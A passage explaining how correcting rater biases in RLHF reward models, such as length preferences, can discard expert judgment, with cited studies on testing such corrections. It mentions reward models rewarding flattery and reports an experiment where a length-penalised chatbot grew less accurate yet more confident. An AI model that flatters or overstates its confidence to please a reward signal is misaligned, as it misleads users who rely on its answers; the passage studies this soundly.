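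Correcting for a rater who never gives more than 70 seems harmless, but correcting for a rater's preferences can discard expert judgment. Suppose one rater is a pharmacist who prefers answers that include warnings about drug interactions, which make the answers longer. A model with a separate length preference for each rater could represent this as a personal liking for long answers, and more ratings would only make that estimate more certain. If developers removed that preference, they would discard the judgment of the rater who knew most about the subject. The correction would also leave in the reward any weakness for flattery that all the raters shared.

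*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how a single rater changes during a session. If someone prefers detailed answers in the morning and short ones when tired, comparing the two periods shows that their state affects their judgments. Calling the tired judgments distorted requires a further assumption, since many chatbot users are tired too.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) offers a way to choose such premises. Raters may stand in for the developers' own judgment, supply evidence about facts, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. If a rater is giving evidence about whether a dose is safe, an unusual answer may well be an error to correct. But if the rater has authority over how formal a chatbot should be, the same correction would override a choice the rater was entitled to make. The paper recommends separating these questions instead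 of using one procedure for all of them.

### What would count as evidence of absorption?

Researchers could ask experts to prepare three versions of each answer: a short one, a padded one, and one with useful content added to reach the same length as the padded one. Testing a method that subtracts a length term requires the short version, because the subtracted terms cancel when two answers are equally long. If experts say the added content makes the answer better but the corrected reward model no longer scores it above the short version, the correction has removed reward for useful content. For methods that change a model's internal activations, a smaller reward gap between the padded and useful versions would also be evidence of this.

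No study seems to have run this test for length. Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended answers. The algebra shows that if longer answers are better on average, removing the whole correlation with length removes some of their value. The size of the loss and whether it outweighs the benefit of less padding depend on the answers.

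Researchers would also need to test the chatbot trained on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that lowers the true reward, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. In their proof, the reward model, correction and test answers stay the same, and the outcome depends on which language model the developers start from. They also surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases and found that none had enough evidence to certify success.

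In their own experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a fixed penalty on length. Its average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But its accuracy on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. They attribute this to reward models giving hedged answers lower scores, an effect that a length penalty reinforces. A test that measured only length would have counted the training as a success. However, the penalty was fixed in advance, so this is not a case of a learned bias term absorbing value.
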